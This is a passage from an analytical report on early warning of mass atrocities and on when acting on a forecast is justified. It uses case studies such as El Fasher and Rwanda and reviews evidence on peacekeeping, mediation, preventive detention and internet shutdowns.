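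Mass killing does far more damage, which lowers the threshold for acting, but its probabilities are also much lower. About 5% of the listed countries see a new mass killing within a year. That rate is high enough to justify country studies and diplomacy, and perhaps year-long mediation. At most four countries in the 2024–25 edition could have passed a 20% threshold, and mass killings were already under way in at least two of them, Sudan and Myanmar.

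In a country that has long been at peace, today's forecasts can justify sending mediators up to a year before the predicted violence. Sending troops or detaining people requires evidence from closer to the event, such as reports that a militia is handing out weapons.

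## Case records: what happened after warnings were given

In some of the worst massacres of recent decades, governments had evidence from close to the event. In Rwanda, an informant told the UN where a militia hid its weapons. In the Sudanese city of El Fasher, satellite images showed the attackers' vehicles at the last minefield. Neither warning led to a response that stopped the killing. Cases in which no mass violence followed a warning are harder to interpret.

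### El Fasher, 2024–2025

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. The RSF besieged El Fasher, the army's last big stronghold in the western region of Darfur, in the spring of 2024 and took the city on 26 October 2025. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the offensive, UN News (2026) reports. At least 4,400 people died in the city and over 1,600 on the roads out, according to *War crimes committed in Sudan's El-Fasher*. In one attack, RSF fighters fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 people sheltering in a dormitory and killed about 500. The UN office based its count on interviews with more than 140 victims and witnesses, and considers the real toll significantly higher. Sheera (2026) puts the toll above 60,000 in *David Lammy ‘Could Have Prevented Genocidal Massacre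 in Sudan’*, an article for the campaigning outlet Novara Media.

The most detailed warnings came from Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab. Its director, Nathaniel Raymond, described them to British MPs at a June 2026 hearing, transcribed in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). The lab combined satellite images with open-source reports and location data from phones that RSF members carried. Raymond mentioned no forecasting model, and he described the danger in words such as "imminent", without giving a probability. A yearly country ranking would have added little, since Sudan was already near the top and it cannot show which city is in danger.

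There was little doubt that the RSF would massacre civilians if it took the city, because it and allied militias had slaughtered civilians in El Geneina, another Darfur city, in 2023. But for a year and a half, it was uncertain whether the city would fall.

The danger in El Fasher was public knowledge by May 2024, when an MP asked the British government about the risk of atrocities there. According to Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records, the minister replied that Britain had led negotiations on a UN Security Council press statement urging both sides to de-escalate. Britain is the Council's "penholder" on Sudan, meaning it drafts the resolutions.

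That month Raymond told Foreign Office officials that phones from RSF bases had turned up in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He says they asked him to publish the data because the UAE was pressuring the government, which wanted someone else to make the accusation first. The lab published evidence about weapons instead, so it could keep using the phone data for warnings. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

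In June 2024 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2736, drafted by Britain, which demanded that the RSF end the siege. Raymond says that the lab then saw RSF vehicles halt, and that a confidential source told it the UAE had ordered the pause. Tens of thousands of civilians, perhaps more than 100,000, fled during the pause. When it became clear that nobody would enforce the resolution, the RSF attacked again. The images can show that the vehicles stopped, but the explanation for why they stopped rests on a source that outsiders cannot check.

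Raymond also says that the Foreign Office told the lab in 2024 to warn only once, when it was sure that the city was falling. Kate Ferguson of Protection Approaches, a British charity that works to prevent identity-based violence, gave the MPs the same account and summarised the message as "Don't cry wolf". This instruction set one threshold, close to certainty, for every response, even a public statement or stockpiling medicine, although most responses are too late by the time a city is certainly falling.

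The early warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. If the resolution did cause the pause, an official who saw only that the city was still standing could have counted the warnings as false.

In October 2024 British officials wrote an options paper on protecting civilians across Sudan. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*, a review by Britain's independent aid watchdog, lists its four options: an international protection mechanism, protection led by local groups, work on accountability and with the armed groups, and more protection through humanitarian aid. The Foreign Office chose the last and least ambitious, and gave an extra £10m to the International Committee of the Red Cross for protection and other work. Officials told the reviewers that the Sudan team was too overstretched to run a complex new programme. Shayna Lewis of the human rights organisation Paema saw the choice as a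 sign that the government gave the issue low priority, according to Arab News' *UK rejected plans to help stop atrocities in Sudan, says report*. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a further resolution on protecting civilians, which the other 14 members of the UN Security Council supported.

The next warning concerned Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher that held at least 500,000 displaced people. Raymond says that when staff of David Lammy, then foreign secretary, were visiting Chad in early 2025, he told them the threat to the camp was urgent. The RSF burned part of the camp in February and captured it in April, while Lammy was hosting a conference on Sudan in London. Many residents were already starving, and some died on the road as they fled. The lab knows of no statement Britain made about the attack at the time.

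On 26 September 2025, a month before the city fell, the lab briefed Britain's mission to the UN. RSF vehicles were in position to breach the last minefield, and the lab considered the defenders neutralised. It gave a British diplomat a draft cable urging London to plan for genocidal killing. Raymond believes, but does not know, that the diplomat sent it. He says the diplomat despaired at the lack of options from London.

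Raymond thinks Britain could have done four things: say publicly that genocidal killing was imminent, name the UAE as the RSF's main backer, build a coalition earlier, and enforce the 2024 resolution. He accuses two successive governments of putting their relationship with the UAE first. Baroness Chapman, the minister for development and Africa, told the same hearing that she would be surprised if it were so simple. She said that about a dozen countries were interfering in Sudan and that naming one of them can mean losing all influence over that country. She also said she did not believe ministers had ever turned down the most ambitious option on Sudan. That is compatible with the watchdog's account if officials made the choice without putting it to ministers. Chapman became Africa minister only in September 2025 and had not yet read Raymond's written evidence. Raymond has an interest in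 showing that his warnings were good enough to act on.

The British government has since enlarged its Sudan teams, adopted more of the 2024 options and launched a Coalition on Atrocity Prevention for Sudan, according to a follow-up review by ICAI. The first test of these changes is El Obeid, a besieged city in the Kordofan region. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Security Council warned of an imminent risk of mass atrocities there and demanded that the RSF halt its assault. The Foreign Office says it sent specific instructions to its embassies and spoke to Egypt and the UAE. In July the deputy prosecutor of the International Criminal Court told the Council, "We cannot say we did not know," according to Arab News' *Why fears are growing that Sudan's El-Obeid could become the next El-Fasher* (2026). *Sudan's army seizes town in Kordofan, easing pressure on besieged Al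 Obeid* (Hendawi, 2026) reports that the army took a nearby town and secured a supply route later that month. The city was still under siege in early August, according to Arab News' *El-Obeid* (2026). If it is spared, the army's advance may have done more to protect it than diplomacy did.

### Rwanda, 1994

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general in command of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informant from a Hutu militia. The man said he had orders to register all Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He offered to reveal an arms cache and described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops.

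Dallaire's cable was specific about the place, the method and the victims, but it relied on a single informant, and Dallaire wrote that he could not rule out a trap. He proposed to raid the cache within 36 hours. UN headquarters refused because it considered the raid beyond his mandate, and told him to inform Rwanda's president and three embassies. No statistical model was involved, and the US government set up its task force for forecasting state failure only that year. A later joint evaluation by donors and aid agencies found that the UN had poor structures for collecting and analysing such information.

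The genocide began on 7 April. Militiamen and soldiers killed at least half a million people in about 100 days. Soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day, and Belgium then withdrew its troops, as the informant had predicted. Two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council cut the authorised force from about 2,500 to 270.

### Warnings followed by peace

In late 1992, during the war in Bosnia, newly independent Macedonia feared that the fighting would spread to its territory. Its president asked the UN for troops before any fighting had begun there. The Security Council agreed in December, and about 1,000 peacekeepers patrolled the borders with Serbia and Albania in the UN's first preventive deployment. The warning was based on diplomats' judgement, not a model, and included no probability or date.

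Macedonia had no war while the troops were there. This is consistent with successful prevention, but Serbia was already supporting wars in Bosnia and Croatia and may never have intended to attack. The mission ended in February 1999, when China vetoed its renewal shortly after Macedonia had recognised Taiwan. A month later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, just across the border. In 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian government for several months. The timing is some evidence that the troops had helped, but this was a rebellion, and the troops had been watching the borders mainly for outside threats.

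Chapman gave the MPs a more recent example. At the beginning of 2026 the British government thought a conflict involving Ethiopia and Eritrea was imminent. She raised it at every meeting with an Ethiopian minister, and by June it looked less imminent. She said she could never claim it had been prevented.

Burundi comes close to a clear false alarm, meaning a warning followed by no response and no violence. In December 2015, after months of killings in the capital, the African Union authorised 5,000 troops and declared that it would not allow another genocide. It based this partly on a visit by Africa's human rights commission, and did not rely on a statistical forecast. Burundi's president threatened to fight the troops, and in January 2016 African leaders decided not to send them without his consent.

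The predicted genocide did not happen, but the government's forces went on killing and torturing opponents, and UN investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that they had committed crimes against humanity. The warning was right about grave violence by the state but seems to have been wrong about genocide. Even that error is uncertain, because the threat of intervention may have restrained the government, and hundreds of thousands of people had already fled.

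### What officials say holds them back

In March 2025 the European Commission held a workshop on forecasting in Brussels for researchers and policymakers, and surveyed the policymakers. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports that most respondents regularly used quantitative data but few used AI tools. They blamed limited access to data and tools, a lack of training, doubts about data quality and a shortage of time. They wanted tools that would fit into the briefings they already write. Because they had come to the workshop, they were probably keener on forecasting than their colleagues.

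Speakers at the workshop said many desk officers cannot easily read statistical output, and some decision-makers trust intelligence gathered by people more than any model. A probability alone also leaves out what officials ask next, such as who is fighting and how many people are in danger. One speaker said policymakers had paid little attention to early machine-learning forecasts. Others said officials resist algorithmic decision-making and lack money to act early.

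A survey of this kind is likely to find problems that better software could solve, because few officials will write on a form that their minister does not want to offend an ally. Participants in the panel discussion did say that early warning depends on political will and on institutions that are ready to act. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, a report on the Data for Peace conference held in Stockholm in June 2026, likewise lists trust, accountability and political will among the harder questions, after data and modelling.

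Ferguson described an obstacle distinct from poor tools and political interests. When a crisis approaches, she said, Whitehall officials habitually ask for more evidence. No rule sets how much evidence obliges anyone to act, and officials who hesitate face no consequences. She proposed a duty to put serious warnings before a minister, which Chapman thought could work if officials used it sparingly. At a House of Commons hearing in June 2023, a witness had said that, as far as they knew, the Foreign Office still had no proper early-warning system in Sudan. According to Parallel Parliament's *Darfur* (2025), the government says its atrocity specialists had worked with the Sudan teams since April 2023 and had assessed the risk of atrocities.

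*Warning about War* (2019), by the political scientists Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, is the main comparative study of the subject. It compares how the US, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the OSCE (a European security body) handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Meyer and colleagues treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person who warns and the person who listens. They challenge the common view that leaders simply lack the will to listen.

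The El Fasher case partly supports them. Ferguson felt that officials saw outside experts as adversaries, and the instruction not to cry wolf suggests the same. But the Foreign Office officials who asked Raymond to publish his phone data evidently believed him, and they still could not get their government to confront the UAE.

### Too uncertain, or against someone's interests?

One explanation for inaction, plausible for most warnings, is that they were too uncertain to pass a sensible threshold for action. Only about 5% of the countries on the Early Warning Project's high-risk list see a new mass killing within a year, so a government can reasonably decline to send troops to all 30. Sometimes governments hardly see the danger at all. Few expected the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, a year after the prime minister won the Nobel Peace Prize.

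The explanation is weak for El Fasher, even in 2024. Suppose an official that year thought the city had a one-in-four chance of falling within the year, and that a massacre was 80% likely if it fell, which makes the overall risk of a massacre 20%. At the IMF paper's $900,000 per death, a programme costing £10m (about $13m) would be worth funding if it had a 7% chance of preventing a massacre of 1,000 people. For a massacre of 6,000, a 1.2% chance would be enough. Officials could reasonably have doubted that any programme would reach 7%, but that doubt is about the programme's effectiveness, not the forecast.

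If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, the response should have grown as the danger became clearer, but it did not in either of the two worst cases. The strongest international step on El Fasher came in June 2024, when the city's fall was far from certain, and nothing comparable followed the briefing of September 2025. The Security Council withdrew most of its troops from Rwanda after the killing had started. A defender of the governments could reply that a certain massacre a month away may be harder to stop than a possible one a year away. That is a fair point about September 2025, but it also means that waiting for certainty was a mistake.

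The other explanation is that interests and vetoes decided the outcome regardless of how likely the violence was. Neither Russia's veto in November 2024 nor China's veto over Macedonia depended on the level of risk. But vetoes cannot explain every case, since Russia let the June 2024 resolution pass by abstaining, and Britain did not need anyone's permission to issue a public warning.

A government's interests can also enter the decision rule as a harm of acting, for example if it fears that speaking out will lose it a trade and defence partner. If it also counts only its own small share of the damage from the violence, even a perfect forecast may not change its decision. Chapman's defence was instead that public accusations might not work and could lose Britain the influence it needs for peace talks, which amounts to saying that their effectiveness is low and their harm high. Raymond cites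 the pause of June 2024 as evidence for the opposite view. The public record cannot show which of these considerations decided British policy, because the government's internal papers on the UAE remain unpublished.

On either account, a more accurate forecast would probably have made little difference to El Fasher in its last months, because the disagreement was about what pressure on the UAE would achieve and what its drawbacks would be. Better forecasts could help more at an earlier stage, when a government is choosing which of many tense countries to send a mediator to.

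### What case records cannot show

Researchers and parliaments investigate disasters. In the invented table of 1,000 district-months, an investigator who studied only the ten outbreaks would find warnings before six of them and conclude that officials had ignored good warnings. The investigator would not see the 44 warnings that no outbreak followed, but the officials had to deal with all 50 without knowing which six were right.

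Hindsight makes the selection bias worse. Many people issue warnings about any troubled country, so after a massacre someone can nearly always find a person who predicted it. Dallaire's cable became famous because the informant was right, while cables from informants who were lying or mistaken mostly stay in the archive. Case records can therefore show that a warning existed and how officials handled it, but not how often such warnings are right or what share of peaceful cases drew one.

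Successful interventions are also missing from the records, because a crisis that mediators defuse looks like a false alarm, and neither leads to an inquiry. Their absence makes prevention look less effective than it is, while the absence of false alarms makes warnings look more reliable than they are. These errors have opposite effects on the choice of a threshold for acting, and they may not cancel out.

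Participants at the Brussels workshop wanted researchers to document cases in which early warning led to action, partly to strengthen the case for funding prevention. They also recognised that a collection of successes would be as selective as a collection of disasters. More usefully, they proposed a structured database of past interventions that would record dates, places and what each government did. To measure how often warnings are right, the database would also have to include warnings that nobody acted on, as a log of forecasts and responses would.

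## What intervention achieves and what false alarms cost

Case records cannot show how well a response worked, but studies that compare many crises come closer. They provide estimates for two terms in the threshold formula: the effectiveness of a response and the harm it does when no violence was coming. Most researchers measure deaths, or months with violence, in wars that have already started, so anyone who uses their results for prevention is assuming that a response works about as well before a war as during one.

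### Why simple comparisons mislead

Africa Portal's *Do peacekeepers bring peace?* tracks deaths around ten large peacekeeping missions in Africa since 2000. Deaths kept rising after the missions arrived and began to fall only after three years. But the UN sends peacekeepers to wars that are getting worse, so deaths would probably have risen for a while anyway, and the rise is weak evidence that peacekeepers do little good.

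*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) shows how strong this selection is. It divides Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 km and follows them from 1994 to 2020. In squares that hosted peacekeepers at some point, deadly violence occurred in 19% of years, compared with 6% in squares that never did. This comparison understates the gap because it excludes 9,507 squares that saw neither peacekeepers nor deadly violence. Including them lowers the 6% to about 1%.

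Missions also move towards violence once they are in a country. Hultman and Corsant-Colat (2025), in *Being Present Where It Counts*, tracked UN bases in African countries month by month from 2012 to 2022 and counted 398 reinforcements. The more civilians rebels had killed in a grid square over the previous six months, the more likely the mission was to reinforce it, although the estimated chance in any one month stayed below about 4%. Their model uses past killings and no forecasts.

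The bias can also make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. Voeten (2013), in *Does Peacekeeping Reduce Violence Against Civilians*, points out that the UN may send more troops after a spell of unusually bad violence that would have died down anyway. Voeten thinks researchers can mostly correct for this by modelling how violence rises and falls over time.

### Peacekeepers

Hultman, Kathman and Shannon's *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013) compared monthly numbers of UN troops and police with monthly civilian deaths in Africa's armed conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Fewer civilians died as the UN committed more personnel, and the difference was large for missions with several thousand troops and several hundred police. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, the same researchers estimated about 22 combat deaths a month without UN troops and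 about 6 with 10,000 troops, or 73% fewer.

Zeng puts UN peacekeeping at over $6bn a year for more than 70,000 personnel, or roughly $86,000 each. Ten thousand peacekeepers cost about $860m a year, so if they prevent 16 combat deaths a month, each death prevented costs about $4.5m. Such a mission would not pay for itself on combat deaths alone if preventing a death is valued at $900,000, as in the IMF model, but it would at $9m. Preventing civilian deaths, displacement and lost growth would add to the benefit, and a mission in a bloodier war would probably save more people for the same money. Mueller and Rauh assume that one response costs $1bn a month, about twice what the UN spends per month on all its peacekeeping.

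Matthew Kocher re-analysed the data behind the 2013 result a year later and found "little evidence" of an effect, according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, and Hultman, Kathman and Shannon published a reply. Findings about civilian deaths are fragile because a few massacres account for so many of the deaths. In Zeng's data, squares that hosted peacekeepers average 39 civilian deaths a year, fifteen times the figure elsewhere, but the difference isn't statistically significant, largely because of the extreme death toll in Rwanda in 1994.

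A natural experiment gives better evidence. African countries take turns on the UN Security Council, regardless of how any particular war is going. A seat gives a country more power to steer peacekeepers towards the conflicts it cares about, so some wars gain or lose troops for reasons unrelated to the killing there. *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek 2020) used these shifts to estimate the effect of peacekeepers and found that they protect civilians. In Zeng's summary, additional peacekeepers led to fewer civilian deaths in the following month. The method fails if a Council seat affects a war in some other way, such as by bringing aid or diplomatic attention.

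Peacekeepers' effectiveness seems to depend on who is doing the killing. Hultman and Corsant-Colat describe an earlier study of African missions from 2000 to 2011, which found less killing by rebels around UN bases but no reduction in killing by government forces. Missions in that period were also less likely to deploy where the state was attacking civilians. From 2012 to 2022 they did reinforce such places, though less consistently than places where rebels were killing. Reinforcement alone doesn't show that government forces then killed fewer people. Forecasts of mass killing often concern a government's own forces, and in those cases an official should assume that peacekeepers will be less effective and therefore set a higher threshold for sending them, even if the government would let them in.

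Reviews of the literature reach different verdicts, partly because they examine different outcomes. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, consider the question of whether peacekeeping works largely settled and want research to turn to how, when and why. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Peace Operations* covers 129 reports, only nine of which deal with mass atrocities themselves, and found mixed results on preventing mass atrocities and closely related outcomes. An earlier edition, *The Effect of Peace Operations on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, rated the evidence for early deployment as moderate and found stronger evidence that large forces and the host country's cooperation help. Acting on an early warning is therefore a reasonable bet, but a small force sent early may achieve less than a large one sent later.

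The benefit may also end when the troops leave. Zeng finds that peacekeepers make violence less likely for as long as the study follows them, but that deaths rise after missions withdraw in stages. Uninterrupted deployments lasted 5.9 years on average. If a mission saves 300 lives a year for five years, and its departure leads to 200 additional deaths a year for the next five, it saves 500 lives in total, but an evaluation that ended when the troops left would count 1,500.

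South Kivu in the Democratic Republic of the Congo looks like an example. UN troops left the province in June 2024 at the government's request, and the Institute for Security Studies describes an acute gap in protection since then. More than 1.2 million people there fled their homes between November 2025 and March 2026. But violence also escalated in North Kivu and Ituri, where the mission stayed, so the withdrawal can explain only part of the escalation in South Kivu.

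Lead time limits how much any forecast can help peacekeeping. Zeng notes that a new mission often needs about six months to reach full strength after the Security Council approves it, so a forecast for next month can guide only a mission already in the country. Judging by the 398 reinforcements in ten years, even missions already there seem to move rarely.

### Peace deals, mediation and budgets

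A power-sharing agreement gives former enemies a share of political office, military command or control over resources. *Building Bridges to Peace* (Mueller and Rauh, 2023) explains that these agreements look useless because countries sign them while caught in cycles of violence, which often continue afterwards but would probably have continued without an agreement too.

Their remedy is to match countries on forecast risk. Suppose a model gives two countries the same risk, and both have violence in 60% of months. One signs an agreement, and its share falls to 45%. The other signs nothing, and its share falls to 50%. The agreement's estimated effect is the five-point difference, a reduction of one tenth, rather than the full 15-point fall. The study uses machine forecasts to evaluate agreements, but nobody used them to decide when to seek one.

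Estimates of the effect vary between versions of the research. An early version of *Building Bridges to Peace* covers 440 agreements and reports that, on average, violence occurred 8% less often and its intensity fell by 18%. A later version reports that violence drops immediately and that the effect strengthens over time. The IMF paper by Mueller and colleagues cites the research as evidence that reductions of close to 50% are possible. It does not call that the average, so 50% probably describes what agreements can achieve in favourable cases or after some time.

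Matching removes only the differences that the forecast can detect. Two armies may sign an agreement and stop fighting because they are running out of money, which a model based on news and past deaths may not detect. The estimates then overstate the effect of agreements. They also measure the effect of an agreement that exists, while a foreign ministry can only send mediators, who may not secure one.

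A randomised trial avoids the selection problem. In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014), Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair studied a campaign in rural Liberia that taught people to settle disputes by negotiation and mediation. A lottery assigned the training to 86 of 246 towns, where it reached about 15% of adults. A year later, these towns had resolved more land disputes and had less violence than the others, and people who had not attended benefited too. After three years, violent disputes were still less common in the trained towns.

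The trial did not use a forecast to choose towns, although the same researchers' survey forecasts of violence in Liberian communities could in principle be used for this. Quarrels over farmland are far smaller than wars, and a method that calms neighbours may do nothing about an armed group with foreign backers. Even a mild response like this training can harm people. Towns that received it saw more extrajudicial punishment, and after three years residents with political connections felt more secure in their property while others felt less so.

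The IMF estimate that an unexpected improvement in a government's budget cuts conflict deaths by about 9% also relies on forecast risk. Mueller and colleagues compared countries whose projected fiscal balance had jumped between consecutive half-yearly editions of the IMF's projections with others that had a similar predicted intensity of conflict. They followed both groups for two years before and after the jump. The groups had moved in parallel beforehand, which supports the comparison, but the economists warn that problems in separating cause from coincidence "loom large". For example, a rise in oil prices could improve a budget and calm a country at the same time.

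The same paper estimates that IMF programmes lower the chance of any battle death in a month by about 1.5 percentage points, and by around four points after a year. Some of this effect may come from other donors, who often arrive along with the IMF. The IMF published the paper and employs one of its four authors, so outside researchers should check the result.

Responses to atrocities that have already begun have smaller measured effects. Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities* summarises a study by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman of cases from 1975 to 2008. Where killing was on ethnic grounds, military intervention against the perpetrators raised the chance of a decline in severity from 16.5% to 22%. Broache and Cronin-Furman found no effect for sanctions or for neutral military intervention. Where a regime was killing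 political opponents, one Amnesty International report raised the chance of a decline in severity from 63% to 66.5%.

The Digest expresses surprise that one report could achieve nearly as much as a military intervention. The comparison is shaky, because the two figures concern different kinds of killing, and most killing of political opponents would have declined anyway. Amnesty also chooses when to report, so if its researchers gain access to a country as violence eases, their reports will seem to cause the improvement. Still, a report costs so little that even a tiny effect would justify it. The World Peace Foundation's *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox* agrees that public criticism can reduce the scale of killing, but questions whether diplomacy can fundamentally change perpetrators' choices once violence is intense.

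### What the measured values do to the threshold

The table puts these estimates into the basic formula, in which the threshold is the cost of the response divided by the product of its effectiveness and the damage. The response costs $1bn in every row, and the damage is either $10bn or the $100bn that Mueller and Rauh assume for an outbreak.

| Estimate used as effectiveness | Value | Threshold at $100bn damage | Threshold at $10bn damage |
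|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 peacekeepers, combat deaths | 73% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Power-sharing, favourable estimate | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| Power-sharing, average fall in intensity | 18% | 5.6% | 56% |
| Better fiscal balance, conflict deaths | 9% | 11% | above 100% |
| Power-sharing, average fall in occurrence | 8% | 12.5% | above 100% |
| Military intervention, ethnic killing | 6.6% | 15% | above 100% |

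The last value comes from dividing 5.5 by 83.5. Without intervention, 83.5% of cases would not have improved, and intervention reduced that share by 5.5 percentage points. The value overstates effectiveness in that it counts a decline in killing as a success even if the killing did not end. It could also understate effectiveness, because preventing a massacre may be easier than stopping one.

For power-sharing alone, the threshold is 2% if it is 50% effective and 12.5% if it is 8% effective. A country with a 5% risk exceeds the threshold only under the higher estimate of effectiveness. An official who considers the two estimates equally likely should use their average, 29%, which gives a threshold of 3.4%.

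Those thresholds assume that paying for a response guarantees an agreement. If only one mediation attempt in four produces an agreement, and the failures change nothing, mediation is a quarter as effective and the threshold quadruples. For a $1bn effort and $100bn of damage, the threshold is then 8% on the favourable estimate and 22% on the average fall in intensity. About 20% of the best year-ahead warnings for countries at peace for five years are right, which is enough to justify the effort on the favourable estimate but just short on the average one. Mediation usually costs far less than $1bn, however. At $100m the thresholds fall to 0.8% and 2.2%, so cheap attempts are worthwhile even if most of them fail.

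At $10bn of damage, half of the responses in the table are not worth $1bn even if an outbreak is certain.

### Detention before anything has happened

The harm of a false alarm is hardest to measure where authorities detain people in advance. In China, activists often plan protests around well-known dates, such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre on 4 June. *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (Truex 2019) shows that detentions of dissidents rise around these dates. The police don't need a machine forecast for this because they already know when to expect trouble.

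The harm of preventive detention is more certain than the benefit, because everyone detained loses their liberty whether or not they planned anything. Many of the protests would also have been peaceful, so preventing them is a harm too, although the police may record it as a success.

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the code of the police's mobile app in 2019. The app directed officers towards people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or had certain messaging software. Much of the logic consisted of simple rules, such as investigating a driver who was not the car's registered owner. The platform therefore resembles a list of suspicions more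 than a statistical forecast, but officials treated its output as a sign of future danger.

In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706. If a hundred of those flagged had been preparing violence, precision would have been 0.4%. Nobody has published a measurement of the actual precision. When Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture, it found that the system had flagged most of them for lawful, nonviolent behaviour.

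These numbers allow a rough calculation in years instead of money. The worst recent episode of collective violence in the region was the 2009 riot in its capital, Ürümqi, which killed 197 people by the official count. If each of them lost 40 years of life, the total was 7,880 years. If each person detained in that one week of 2017 was held for a year, the detentions took 16,389 years of liberty. Even if another such riot had been certain and the detentions certain to prevent it, they would have taken about twice as many years as they saved. If a year in a camp counts as half a year of lost life, the two totals are about equal, with the detentions slightly higher. In both cases, the probability of a riot needed to justify the detentions is above 100%, and the calculation leaves out torture, separated families and every other week of the campaign.

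The Chinese government defends the campaign by pointing out that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. The campaign may have prevented attacks, or few may have been coming anyway. Officials would also have to show that mass detention achieved more than ordinary police work against the few people planning violence would have.

### Responses that make violence more likely

Some responses may cause more violence than they prevent. If so, no forecast probability justifies them, however accurate the forecast.

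Internet shutdowns may be relevant because governments order them when they expect unrest, believing that rumours spread and crowds gather by phone. Jan Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, found that blackouts in India in 2016 shifted protests from peaceful tactics towards violent ones. He argues that a riot needs much less coordination than a peaceful march, whose organisers must agree on a route and keep discipline. In a later study of African countries, Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo found that protests often continued through shutdowns. Officials ordered these shutdowns on their own judgement, and neither study involves a machine forecast.

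The selection problem also affects this evidence, but here it exaggerates harm, whereas earlier it could hide a benefit. Officials cut the internet where they expect the worst, so violence would be higher after shutdowns even if shutdowns did nothing. Reporting may also distort the figures, since a small peaceful march can go unnoticed in a blackout while a riot still makes the news. The evidence that shutdowns backfire is therefore only suggestive, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on governments, because a shutdown is certain to harm everyone it cuts off and no comparable study shows that it prevents violence.

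Budget cuts are a second example, and the evidence on them controls better for risk. Mueller and colleagues found that when a country's public spending fell short of expectations by at least 1.1% of GDP, conflict deaths rose by 8.5% and the share of months with violence rose by two percentage points. A government that reacts to a warning by cutting spending to build up reserves could therefore raise the risk it is preparing for. They also found that a stronger budget reduces deaths, so whether the response helps or backfires seems to depend on how a government improves its finances. They stress that these are averages and will not hold in every country.

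Protection forces can also kill civilians. Khadka (2025), in *Why Protectors Become Predators*, studies African Union peacekeepers in Somalia who killed civilians they had a mandate to protect, and considers revenge for attacks on comrades as one possible motive. If revenge is the motive, the danger grows with the number of attacks on the force, so troops may do more harm where the forecast risk is highest. An official who estimates effectiveness from the average mission would miss this pattern.

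More force does not always make things worse. Zeng finds that deaths in fighting fell when the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo went on the offensive against armed groups in 2013, although the operation had limited success in protecting civilians. The operation therefore looks more successful if judged by battle deaths alone than by attacks on civilians.

### Who pays for each mistake

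Taxpayers fund a wasted mediation, innocent people lose their liberty in a mistaken detention, and a missed outbreak kills people who live where it happens. The officials who set the threshold for acting often bear none of these losses, and they tend to count the costs in their own budget. In an invented example, a riot in a district of two million people would do $50m of damage, and a five-day internet shutdown has a 20% chance of preventing it. The order costs the authorities $100,000, and each resident loses $1 a day in sales, wages and missed payments, or $10m in total. Even if the riot were certain, the shutdown would avoid only $10m of damage on average. Counting only their own costs, the authorities would order it whenever the probability of a riot exceeded 1%. With residents' losses included, the threshold is just over 100%, so the shutdown is never worthwhile. If the state had to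 compensate residents, their losses would enter its budget and the two thresholds would agree.

Adding up gains and losses also hides who receives which. Suppose a town's majority fears a riot by its minority, and police detain 200 young men from the minority on a forecast of 10%. If the forecast is right and the detentions work, the benefit goes mostly to shopkeepers and residents who might have been attacked. Nine times in ten, the 200 men lose their freedom for nothing. The formula gives the same result when the people at risk of detention are also the ones it would protect, though the two cases differ morally. A government could reflect that difference by requiring that a group facing coercion can expect to gain from it, a test most preventive detention would fail.

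Repeated forecasts concentrate the burden further. A model that relies on past violence will give high scores to the same districts each year, so their residents experience most of the false alarms. If a district has a 20% risk each year and police respond every time, its residents should expect about eight false alarms and two outbreaks over ten years. Even if each response is mild, eight of them may convince residents that the police treat them as suspects. They may then stop reporting the threats that would make the next warning more accurate.

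Inaction can be just as unfair. The residents of El Fasher had no say when Britain chose its least ambitious option, and they suffered the consequences. Where possible, officials can ask the people under threat whether they fear needless intervention or inaction more. Macedonia's president asked the UN for troops in 1992, and communities can ask for mediators, patrols or early supplies of food. A government's answer carries less weight when the government is itself the danger, since it will refuse help that its victims would welcome.

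Data on the harm interventions cause are also much harder to find than data on their effectiveness. The Uppsala database records deaths by place and date, so researchers can estimate how many lives peacekeepers save. No comparable record exists of people detained over riots that never happened, or of wages lost in shutdowns, and the governments that hold this information have reasons not to publish it. The Xinjiang figures became public through a leak. An official who counts these harms as zero because no figure is available will set the threshold for coercive responses too low.

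## Systems in which a threshold starts the response

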